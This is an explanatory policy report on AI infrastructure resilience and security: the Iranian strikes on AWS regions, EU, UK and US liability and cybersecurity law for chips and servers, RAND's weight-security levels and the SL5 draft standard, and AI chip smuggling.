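Two of the three zones in the UAE were down at once, so customers whose backup was in a second zone could lose both their main system and the backup. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, lists three large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem among the companies that suffered outages. AI services run in the same buildings as other cloud services. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, though the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its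 work.

On 3 March, in the first days of the disruption, Chan (2026) wrote in *Iran's revenge* that it seemed local and limited and that repairs in the UAE were progressing. Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. By the end of April, AWS had suspended billing in its UAE and Bahrain regions and expected repairs to take several months.

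On 15 September AWS acknowledged that some of its customers' data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that AWS could not recover anything customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one particular UAE zone. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and the region's shared equipment, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In a statement quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*, AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". AWS has not said how much data it lost or how many customers were affected.

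The strikes strongly support the resilience view in one respect. According to AWS, most customers re-established their services in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. They did not need to know who had sent the drones or whether AWS was at fault. A copy in a distant region allowed them to recover, and each customer could decide whether to pay for one.

The strikes also show that "the operator" can mean two companies. AWS runs the buildings, and a bank or a delivery service runs its own service in them. AWS tells customers that resilience is a shared responsibility. It commits to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its cloud available, and it makes customers responsible for backing up and replicating their data, even on services that AWS manages. A customer that relied on three zones and lost everything had therefore taken the precaution AWS recommends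 against the loss of one zone, but lacked a usable backup outside those zones, which would have helped.

Some customers were not allowed to keep a backup abroad. Christian points out that the law often requires government agencies, banks and healthcare providers to keep their data inside the country, and that such customers could not move it to a working region abroad. They had to wait for repairs. It seems unfair to blame a hospital for having no foreign backup if its own government had forbidden one. Governments adopt such rules partly to keep data out of the reach of other states, so here a measure meant to protect national freedom of action made the service less resilient. Christian expects that some governments may have to allow foreign backups.

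AWS could not have stopped the drones. Its guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, as Chan observes, and air defence is a job for the state. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE is now considering underground data centres. An operator can choose where to build and how many copies to keep, but a government that wants a data centre to survive a war on its territory will probably have to pay for much of the protection itself.

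### What European and British law requires

Several laws already impose some of these duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to the financial sector, and the NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, covers many other sectors. The UK has a regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system.

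| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, plus technology suppliers that EU supervisors designate as critical | Manage technology risks, report major incidents, test resilience, control dependence on suppliers | In application since January 2025 |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including healthcare, energy, cloud services and data centres | Keep backups and recovery plans, secure the supply chain, warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident | National laws were due in October 2024, and many states were late |
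| UK critical third party regime | Suppliers to the financial sector that the Treasury designates | Meet resilience rules under the joint supervision of three financial regulators | Rules published in November 2024; observers were still expecting designations of AI and cloud companies in July 2026 |

DORA rarely mentions AI, but it covers AI systems that support financial services because they count as information technology. The UK's resilience rules for financial firms work the same way. Shelby points out that these duties are already in force, while the EU has agreed to delay the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. A bank that waits for the AI Act before planning for the loss of a model is therefore failing to meet its current duties.

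Neither DORA nor the British regime protects the European hospital, which is not a financial firm. NIS2 applies to all but the smallest hospitals and to the cloud provider. After the attack on the management controller, both might have to report the incident and explain why they had no working fallback. The provider would also have to explain why it had left a fix uninstalled for a month.

DORA and the British regime are unusual in covering operators' suppliers as well as the operators themselves. In November 2025, EU supervisors designated 19 companies as critical under DORA, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies and impose daily penalties if they do not cooperate. NVIDIA was not among the 19, so the law currently covers banks and their cloud providers but not the chipmaker further up the supply chain.

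### Chips that the operator cannot inspect or replace

An operator could fairly object that this leaves out the supplier that matters most. A bank can test its backup generator, but it cannot examine the circuits of an NVIDIA accelerator, and secure boot prevents it from repairing the firmware. It cannot easily switch to another make of chip, because engineers would have to adapt the model's software and test it again. If one supplier dominates the market, a duty to manage supplier risk may require little more than documenting the operator's dependence on that supplier.

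A supervisor would answer that a bank can plan for losing its accelerators without inspecting them. The bank needs to know what happens to its customers when the accelerators stop, and it can find out by switching them off for an hour. If its staff or an older program can do the work, that fallback protects against every fault that stops the chips, including undiscovered ones that an inspection could miss.

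Using more than one brand of accelerator also helps, though less than it would if the brands had separate suppliers. An operator that can run its model on both NVIDIA's accelerators and Google's TPUs would keep running if a firmware flaw disabled one of them. But both depend on the same few chip, memory and packaging plants, which correspond to the shared building in Brooker's formula. Losing those plants would not stop machines already installed, but replacements for both brands would become scarce at the same time.

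Spare machines may be hard to find even in peacetime. Justin Copie, who heads an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is. A plan to move a model to another region in an emergency works only if that region has enough free accelerators, and after an attack many customers will want them at once. An operator can reserve capacity in advance, but then it pays for idle machines. A bank may accept that cost for its payment system, but for many hospitals a rota of radiologists is probably a more realistic backup.

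Operators can shift some of the burden to suppliers through contracts. DORA requires financial firms to secure audit rights and a transition period in contracts for critical functions, and its definition of a technology service includes firmware updates from a hardware supplier. A bank that owns its servers could perhaps use this to demand more from the company that maintains them, but one that rents its computing has no contract with NVIDIA and must rely on its cloud provider to negotiate. The provider buys enough chips to have bargaining power, while a single hospital does not. Even under a generous contract, the operator would receive compensation after an outage, but this would not restore the service.

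The operator's duty to keep the service running is least useful against harms other than outages, such as the theft of scans or model weights. A spare server does not make them secret again. Also, if operators always pay for failures, the company that wrote the faulty controller firmware has little financial reason to write it better next time, even though only that company can fix the flaw for all its customers at once.

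## The view that manufacturers should answer for insecure products

People who want manufacturers to answer for security argue that a hospital should not pay for a mistake it could not see or fix. After attackers began using the login flaw in AMI's controller firmware, operators could disconnect the controllers or prepare for an outage, but the fix had to start with AMI. NVIDIA has even more control over its accelerators, which run only firmware it has signed.

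Buyers also have trouble rewarding security work they cannot see. Suppose two server makers charge the same price, but one spends an extra €200 per server on testing its firmware. The servers have the same speed and memory, and customers cannot tell which has fewer flaws. The careful maker must absorb the €200 or raise its price and lose sales. A legal duty would impose a similar cost on every maker. Chiara's *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* presents the EU's new law as a response to this kind of market failure in connected devices.

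### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. The rules also cover components sold separately, so they apply to a single accelerator as well as a whole server. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which the Act defines as the company that markets the product under its own name, even if another firm built it. NVIDIA is therefore the manufacturer of an accelerator that TSMC fabricated, and Dell is the manufacturer of a Dell server that contains another company's firmware.

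From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must assess the risks of each product and design it to meet essential requirements. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its default settings must be secure. It also needs access controls, encryption, a record of security-related activity and protection against denial-of-service attacks, where the risk assessment shows that these are relevant.

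After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, normally free of charge, for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It must keep a list of the product's software components and choose parts from other suppliers carefully. It must also deal with vulnerabilities in those parts, so a server maker cannot satisfy a regulator by pointing out that AMI wrote the firmware.

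A manufacturer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum would be €5 billion. That gives even the largest chipmaker a reason to care about security, but the fines go to public authorities, so a hospital that lost service because of an insecure product would get none of the money.

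The Act may conflict with what chipmakers now promise. It makes resistance to denial of service an essential requirement, while NVIDIA excludes denial of service from its threat model for confidential computing. A manufacturer may omit a requirement that does not fit its product if it justifies this in writing, for instance by limiting the product to trusted environments. NVIDIA could reasonably argue that no accelerator can resist an operator who cuts off its power. Regulators will have to decide how far to accept such arguments, including Intel's position that physical attacks are out of scope.

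### Reporting attacks, and the gap before 2027

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that the manufacturer files once on a shared platform, which alerts ENISA and a national response team. That team passes the warning to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. It may delay this in exceptional circumstances, under conditions that the European Commission set out in a separate regulation this year. There is good reason for caution, since a list of unfixed flaws would be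 very useful to an attacker.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. In the hospital's case, a server maker that learned of attacks on its management controllers would have to warn the cloud provider and explain what the provider could do about them. The warning might have arrived in time to prevent the outage, but the provider would still have had to install the fix, which the Act does not require it to do.

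The reporting duty covers products that are already in use. The other duties apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. Coverage depends on when each individual unit reached the EU market, so two identical servers delivered a month apart could have different protection. The Act does not require the manufacturer to provide five years of updates for a server that a European data centre installs today, although that server may well run until 2031.

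### How the Act classifies a GPU, a server and a management controller

Manufacturers of most products check their own compliance with the Act, but some products are classed as "important" or "critical" based on their core function. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101*, important products in Class II always need an outside assessment, while those in Class I need one only if the manufacturer does not follow harmonised standards (official technical rules for meeting the Act) and has no suitable European certificate. Critical products also need an outside assessment unless the Commission requires a European certificate for them.

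The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category in detail without changing the duties the Act imposes. It mentions neither GPUs nor server management controllers, so their places in the table are a matter of interpretation.

| Product | Likely class | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Ordinary | The maker |
| GPU | Ordinary or Class I | The maker, or an outsider if it is in Class I and the maker departs from the standards |
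| Management controller, sold separately | Ordinary or Class I | As for the GPU |
| Host processor with a trusted execution environment | Class I | The maker if it follows the standards, otherwise an outsider |
| Network card | Class I | As for the host processor |
| Hypervisor | Class II | An outsider |
| Trusted Platform Module (a small chip that stores keys) | Critical | An outsider |

A modern GPU has secure boot, key storage and a trusted execution environment, all of which appear in the Commission's descriptions of Class I chips. But those descriptions cover chips that do "central processing" or are custom-designed for a specific function, and a general-purpose GPU fits neither perfectly. To be in Class I, a chip's security features must also aim to protect something beyond the chip itself. NVIDIA could argue that confidential mode protects only what is inside the accelerator, while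 a regulator could argue that it protects the customer's whole service. AMD expects its processors with security features to be in Class I, but its public summary does not mention GPUs.

Containing an important component does not move a server into a stricter class. The Commission gives the example of a news app with a built-in browser, which does not have to go through the procedure for browsers. A rack of AI servers could therefore face a lighter check than one of the cheap key-storage chips inside it. The server maker must still show that the whole machine, including its controller, is secure. If the firmware company supplies only factories outside Europe, the Act may not apply to it directly, and the server maker would be responsible instead.

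Chips that are never sold probably fall outside the Act, which applies to products that a company supplies on the EU market. Its preamble leaves cloud services mostly to NIS2. If Google keeps a TPU in its own data centre and rents out computing time, it has arguably not supplied the TPU to anyone. The law on secure products would then be weakest where the same company makes and operates the chip and the customer has nobody independent to turn to.

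The standards are also late. Poireault (2026) reports in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that the European telecommunications standards body began the approval process for 17 of them only in August. The first supporting standard of any kind came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Class I manufacturers cannot use a harmonised standard to avoid an outside assessment if none exists for their type of chip, and many of them may need an assessor at the same time.

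### Who can claim for a defective product

Compensation comes from a different law, the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new Directive expressly counts software as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

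A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, so a flaw that lets an intruder in can make a server defective. They must also consider how long the manufacturer kept control of the product, and the ability to supply software updates counts as control. A manufacturer that can still update a product may therefore be liable for failing to provide an update that safety required. NVIDIA's exclusive control over its firmware would make it harder for the company to argue that the firmware was no longer its responsibility.

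Suppose the hospital's server falls under the new rules, and a patient with a stroke suffers lasting injury because the scan-sorting model was down. The patient could sue the server maker, the firmware company or both, and each could have to pay the full amount. If those companies are outside the EU, the patient could sue the importer. The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

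- A court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
- It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule that protects against the kind of injury in question. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act might qualify.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a patient who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can get the benefit of a presumption.

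The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. It cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the intruder or the cloud provider that left a fix uninstalled for a month. It would probably argue that a server is no longer defective once a fix is available, but no court has ruled on that under the new Directive.

NVIDIA's statement that it has not authorised its products for medical equipment would help the company less here than in a contract dispute, because a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The statement might still help a little, because a court considers the instructions and reasonably foreseeable uses when it decides how much safety people could expect.

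The Directive applies narrowly to AI hardware because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover the defective product itself.

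| Loss after the attack | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury | Yes, if the patient can establish the defect and the causal link |
| The hospital's lost income | No |
| The cloud provider's ruined server | No |
| Theft of patients' scans | Not in itself, though data protection law may help |
| Theft of an AI developer's model weights | No |

Businesses can claim under the Directive only indirectly. An insurer that compensates the patient may take over the patient's claim where national law or a contract allows this, and perhaps the hospital could do the same. Otherwise, businesses have to rely mostly on their contracts, which favours large buyers such as cloud providers. An AI developer whose weights are stolen could suffer the largest financial loss of anyone in the chain, but the Directive gives it no right to compensation.

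### Lawsuits and federal policy in the United States

American buyers have tried to hold Intel responsible in court for insecure chips. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. These early runs leave traces from which a hostile program can work out data it has no permission to read. The buyers argued that they had paid too much for the chips and that the fixes had then made them slower. A federal court in Oregon handled the cases together and dismissed them, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023. The claims relied heavily on consumer protection law, and the courts held that the buyers had not adequately alleged deceptive or unfair conduct by Intel.

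To prove that a company hid a defect, buyers usually have to show that the company knew about it at the time of sale, which is hard when outside researchers found the flaw later. The EU Directive does not require proof of that knowledge, but it probably would not have helped these buyers because it does not cover overpaying for a chip or losing speed. European and US law therefore differ less on this type of loss than the term "strict liability" suggests.

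Federal policy has relied more on persuasion and purchasing than on legal duties that apply to all manufacturers. In 2024, CISA invited companies to sign a voluntary "secure by design" pledge, a term that means building in protection from the start so that customers do not have to add it. The pledge covered business software but not physical products. Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Requirements And Penalties Grow For Chipmakers* describes a federal plan under which companies that work with the US government must support broad security requirements overseen by NIST, the US standards agency. A chipmaker that never sells to the government could ignore these requirements, but few large ones are in that position.

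The biggest customers also set their own rules. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Google and Microsoft are behind OCP SAFE, a programme that makes suppliers of processors and other devices responsible for the quality and origin of their firmware. Both companies, along with AMD and NVIDIA, also support Caliptra, a shared design for a root of trust in data centre chips. Smaller buyers benefit if suppliers sell everyone the same improved firmware, but this protects them only against the risks that the large customers care about.

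### Objections from chipmakers

Chipmakers worry about paying for attacks that nobody could have foreseen. Processors with the Spectre flaw had been on sale for many years before researchers described it. The Cyber Resilience Act partly accounts for this by barring the sale of products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an attacker could use effectively in practical conditions. Manufacturers must report an exploited vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on someone's system without permission, so a laboratory demonstration does not trigger the duty.

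The Product Liability Directive has a defence for the same situation. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance if an expert elsewhere could have found the flaw. Member states may keep or introduce rules that remove this defence for some products.

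The defence might have protected Intel for a chip sold in 2010, at least until the research appeared. It would probably fail for a login bypass in a management controller, a familiar type of flaw that security researchers, including NVIDIA's, know how to look for. The objection is therefore strong for new kinds of attack on silicon but weak for flaws in much of the firmware that intruders target.

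Fixes can also make hardware slower. Nandan Nayampally of the chip design company Baya Systems told Semiconductor Engineering that the Spectre and Meltdown patches reduced performance by about 20%. If a fix for accelerators had the same effect, an operator with 1,000 of them would need 250 more to restore its output. The Act removes one obstacle to such fixes, since a security update that lowers performance only to reduce risk does not normally count as a substantial modification and so needs no new assessment. But neither law makes the manufacturer pay for the lost speed, so the operator must buy the extra 250 accelerators unless the contract says otherwise. This weakens the claim that these laws make the designer pay for insecure design.

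Responsibility may also be hard to trace among a product's suppliers. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which sells chip design tools and security components, expects companies to "pass the buck" when one package contains small chips from several suppliers. An AI accelerator already combines a processor from one factory with memory from another. Under the Directive, the patient does not have to resolve this dispute, because any liable party can be made to pay in full and then seek a contribution from the others. A business that can claim only under its contracts still faces the dispute.

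The last objection is that small companies may struggle to afford compliance. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon says that some of the affected devices sell for $2 or $3, and that the market will support spending only about 5% of that, or 10 to 15 cents, on security. Scott Best of Rambus says that only a large organisation can afford five to ten people to follow all the standards. It is also unclear how much work will be enough. Andy Heinig of the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS recalls that carmakers needed three or four years to learn what paperwork an earlier safety standard required.

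This matters less for accelerators, whose makers are among the richest companies in the world, than for the many cheaper parts on a server board. The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still report. The Directive lets a larger manufacturer agree in its contract not to recover compensation from a small supplier whose software caused the harm. The patient can still claim full compensation, which the larger company pays. The waiver covers only software, so it does not help a small company that supplies a faulty chip.

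## The view that AI developers should protect the models they build

The Product Liability Directive gives an AI developer no compensation for stolen model weights, so every developer has a commercial reason to guard its own. Many security specialists think developers also have a duty to the public to do so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would have none of the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that developers have for using a model safely. A criminal group might use a stolen model to attack hospitals. The developer would not bear the hospitals' losses, so without a legal duty it will probably spend too little on security.

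The developer is also in a good position to prevent the theft. It creates the weights, is the first to learn what the model can do, and decides how many copies to make and where to run them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how models sit in accelerator memory, notes that training usually takes place on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters. Finished models run on rented accelerators in shared data centres across many locations, and the same weights may serve millions of requests. A developer can keep its best model out of a data centre it does not trust. The largest developers also use so many accelerators that chip designers have good reason to listen to them.

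### RAND's five security levels

A duty to protect weights is vague unless it specifies which attackers to protect them from. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and military takeover. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the group that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

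| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
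| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

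RAND concentrated on weights partly because a file of several terabytes is easier to contain than an idea. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the scheme to the know-how that improves AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. A developer could therefore lose much of its lead even if it guarded its weights perfectly.

### The draft standard for Security Level 5

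The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) lists AI developers, chip providers and data centre operators among the project's participants. The task force published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of what is public. The attacker works for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use a state's existing spying infrastructure.

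They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models may be worth more inside the company than as products. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This first draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

The protected network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks that hold every system with direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, so engineers cannot write and run programs there as they go. A spy could learn secrets from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, so the racks stand in shielded enclosures that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

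An accelerator in an enclave must control access to its own memory, so that even an intruder with full control of the host processor cannot read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell does not meet this requirement because it still relies on the host. They see a promising alternative in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes this dependence. The accelerator must also prevent an intruder from combining permitted operations to leak the weights, which current products cannot do.

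The draft requires tamper protection wherever the chip holds unencrypted data. The chip might, for example, erase the data when it detects an intrusion. This goes well beyond what NVIDIA promises for confidential computing.

Developers must also check their suppliers by keeping an inventory of them, passing security requirements down to subcontractors and inspecting critical parts, for instance with X-rays. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, they test a sample to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware and keep the host out of protected memory. The contract has to specify these features while the designer is still planning the chip, because nobody can add them to the silicon after the design goes to the foundry. A large developer's buying power is most useful at this stage.

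A developer that followed every rule would still depend on the manufacturer, because the draft keeps the requirement that accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

### How a bandwidth limit slows a thief

An intruder who defeats all the other defences still has to get the weights out. The draft therefore requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, whether or not anyone has noticed the intruder. If a model occupies 2 terabytes, for example, copying it at 1 megabyte per second takes about 23 days. The table compares this with two higher limits. It also shows how many people could receive text from the model at once, if each gets 50 tokens per second at four bytes per token. All these figures are invented for illustration.

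| Outbound limit | Time to copy the model | People served at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5,000 |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 500,000 |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 5 million |

Under the lowest limit, the security team has about three weeks to notice a thief who uses the whole connection. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid attention would need 231 days. A thief who could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only six days at full speed.

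RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the invented figures, whether a limit is practical seems to depend on what the model is for. A limit of 1 megabyte per second might suit a research group but would be far too low for a popular chatbot, and a limit high enough for the chatbot would let a thief copy the model in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce legitimate traffic, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

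The limit also makes it harder to train one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange large amounts of data. The draft would require staff to carry any data above the limit between sites on encrypted storage devices, and it acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible. A limit would not stop a rival from collecting the model's answers and training an imitation on them.

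### Legal duties in the EU, California and New York

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the most capable models could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

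The European Commission's *Recital 115*, in the Act's preamble, explains the duty further, mentioning theft, accidental leaks, servers and physical access controls. The article does not exempt rented buildings, so a developer that rents its computing probably has to obtain the necessary protections through its contract with the cloud provider.

The Act covers some models that a company uses only internally. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these include models used in processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only does research for its developer might fall outside the Act, although the SL5 Task Force is most concerned about this kind of model.

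Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires them to:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights
- encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a Trusted Platform Module
- use confidential computing "as appropriate"
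- check the backgrounds of people who might gain access to the weights
- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out

A developer may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose, if it justifies the change to the EU's AI Office. It also sets its own "security goal", which states which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and "other expected threat actors", but the code does not expressly require protection against states. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little, but the duty covers fewer models as freely downloadable ones improve.

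American state law relies mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so the public might never hear of a successful theft by a foreign intelligence service. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

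### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

AI developers' public security commitments mostly don't cover attacks by the most capable states. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, while others had made no public commitment. Anthropic announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including early limits on outbound bandwidth. It aimed these measures mainly at attackers without a state's resources and excluded the most sophisticated insiders from their scope.

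*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that would adopt security measures based on RAND's report "if and when" its models proved proficient at certain dangerous tasks. These measures would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The developer's framework scored zero for measurable security thresholds because it contained none. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model may also start too late, because the chips and buildings in the SL5 draft take years to prepare.

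Outsiders know little about whether developers keep their promises. Developers that signed the EU code describe their security to the AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centre security, noted that developers do not publish their current security level and that some still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

The best-known losses of AI models did not require an attack on hardware. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the company had given the model to selected outsiders, and a copy then spread online. The choice of who receives a copy can therefore matter more than any feature of the chip.

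### Whether a company can resist a state without government help

In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. They propose five levels of staff access. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and people in the most sensitive posts are also interviewed. The company screens them again every 13 months, and nobody may be alone in an area where the weights are accessible. But a company can use only records that the law lets private employers see, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor people. The company's own security chief certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance this provides.

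They suggest that governments help with vetting through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers. Government cooperation could also give developers access to NSA-certified encryption equipment and a US programme of trusted chip factories, both normally closed to companies that do not work for the government. Gekker and colleagues add classified warnings about planned attacks and public money for measures that no company could justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states as the top priority. Some of the authors own shares in a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach SL5.

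The objection is persuasive for the top level. A company cannot threaten a foreign state with retaliation or read its secret communications, so it would be unreasonable to blame the company alone for failing to stop an attack by 1,000 experts with $1 billion. But a developer is still at fault if it leaves weights on laptops or gives too many people access to them. Companies can take most of the measures up to SL3 themselves, and RAND's experts believed many organisations already had a good number of them in place.

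An American agency that vets a developer's staff and helps protect its data centres might also gain influence over who may use the model, which would worry a European government that wants freedom of action. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services spy on companies at home.

The hospital might not benefit much from this protection. A thief who copies the weights of its scan-sorting model does not stop the model from working, and strict protection could make an outage longer. RAND's description of SL5 puts security well ahead of availability. For example, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair an urgent fault.

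## The view that the exporting state should know where its chips are

Even if a developer guarded its weights perfectly, a rival state could train an equally capable model on smuggled chips. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, and the restriction works only if the chips stay where buyers said they would go. The chips have military value because the hardware that trains a chatbot can also train a model to break into an enemy's networks.

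Supporters of location checks argue that the exporting state has to look for diverted chips because nobody else has much reason to. The holder of a smuggled chip has no complaint, the reseller has made a profit and the designer has been paid. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, currently does this searching. It relies on trade and licence records, intelligence, industry tips and visits to foreign buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained and a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible. A computer could check the location of every chip daily, which inspectors cannot do in person.

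### The evidence of smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American officials have little chance to intercept a diverted one. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of which can divert it.

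Indictments and journalists' investigations have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. The true total is twice the known one if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times as large if 90% does. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

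The routes are better documented than the totals. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. The likely routes include purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia, where goods land before travelling on to another country. Kondi also traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips, though the import figure does not show how many of them went on to China. On Russia, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million arrived there through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

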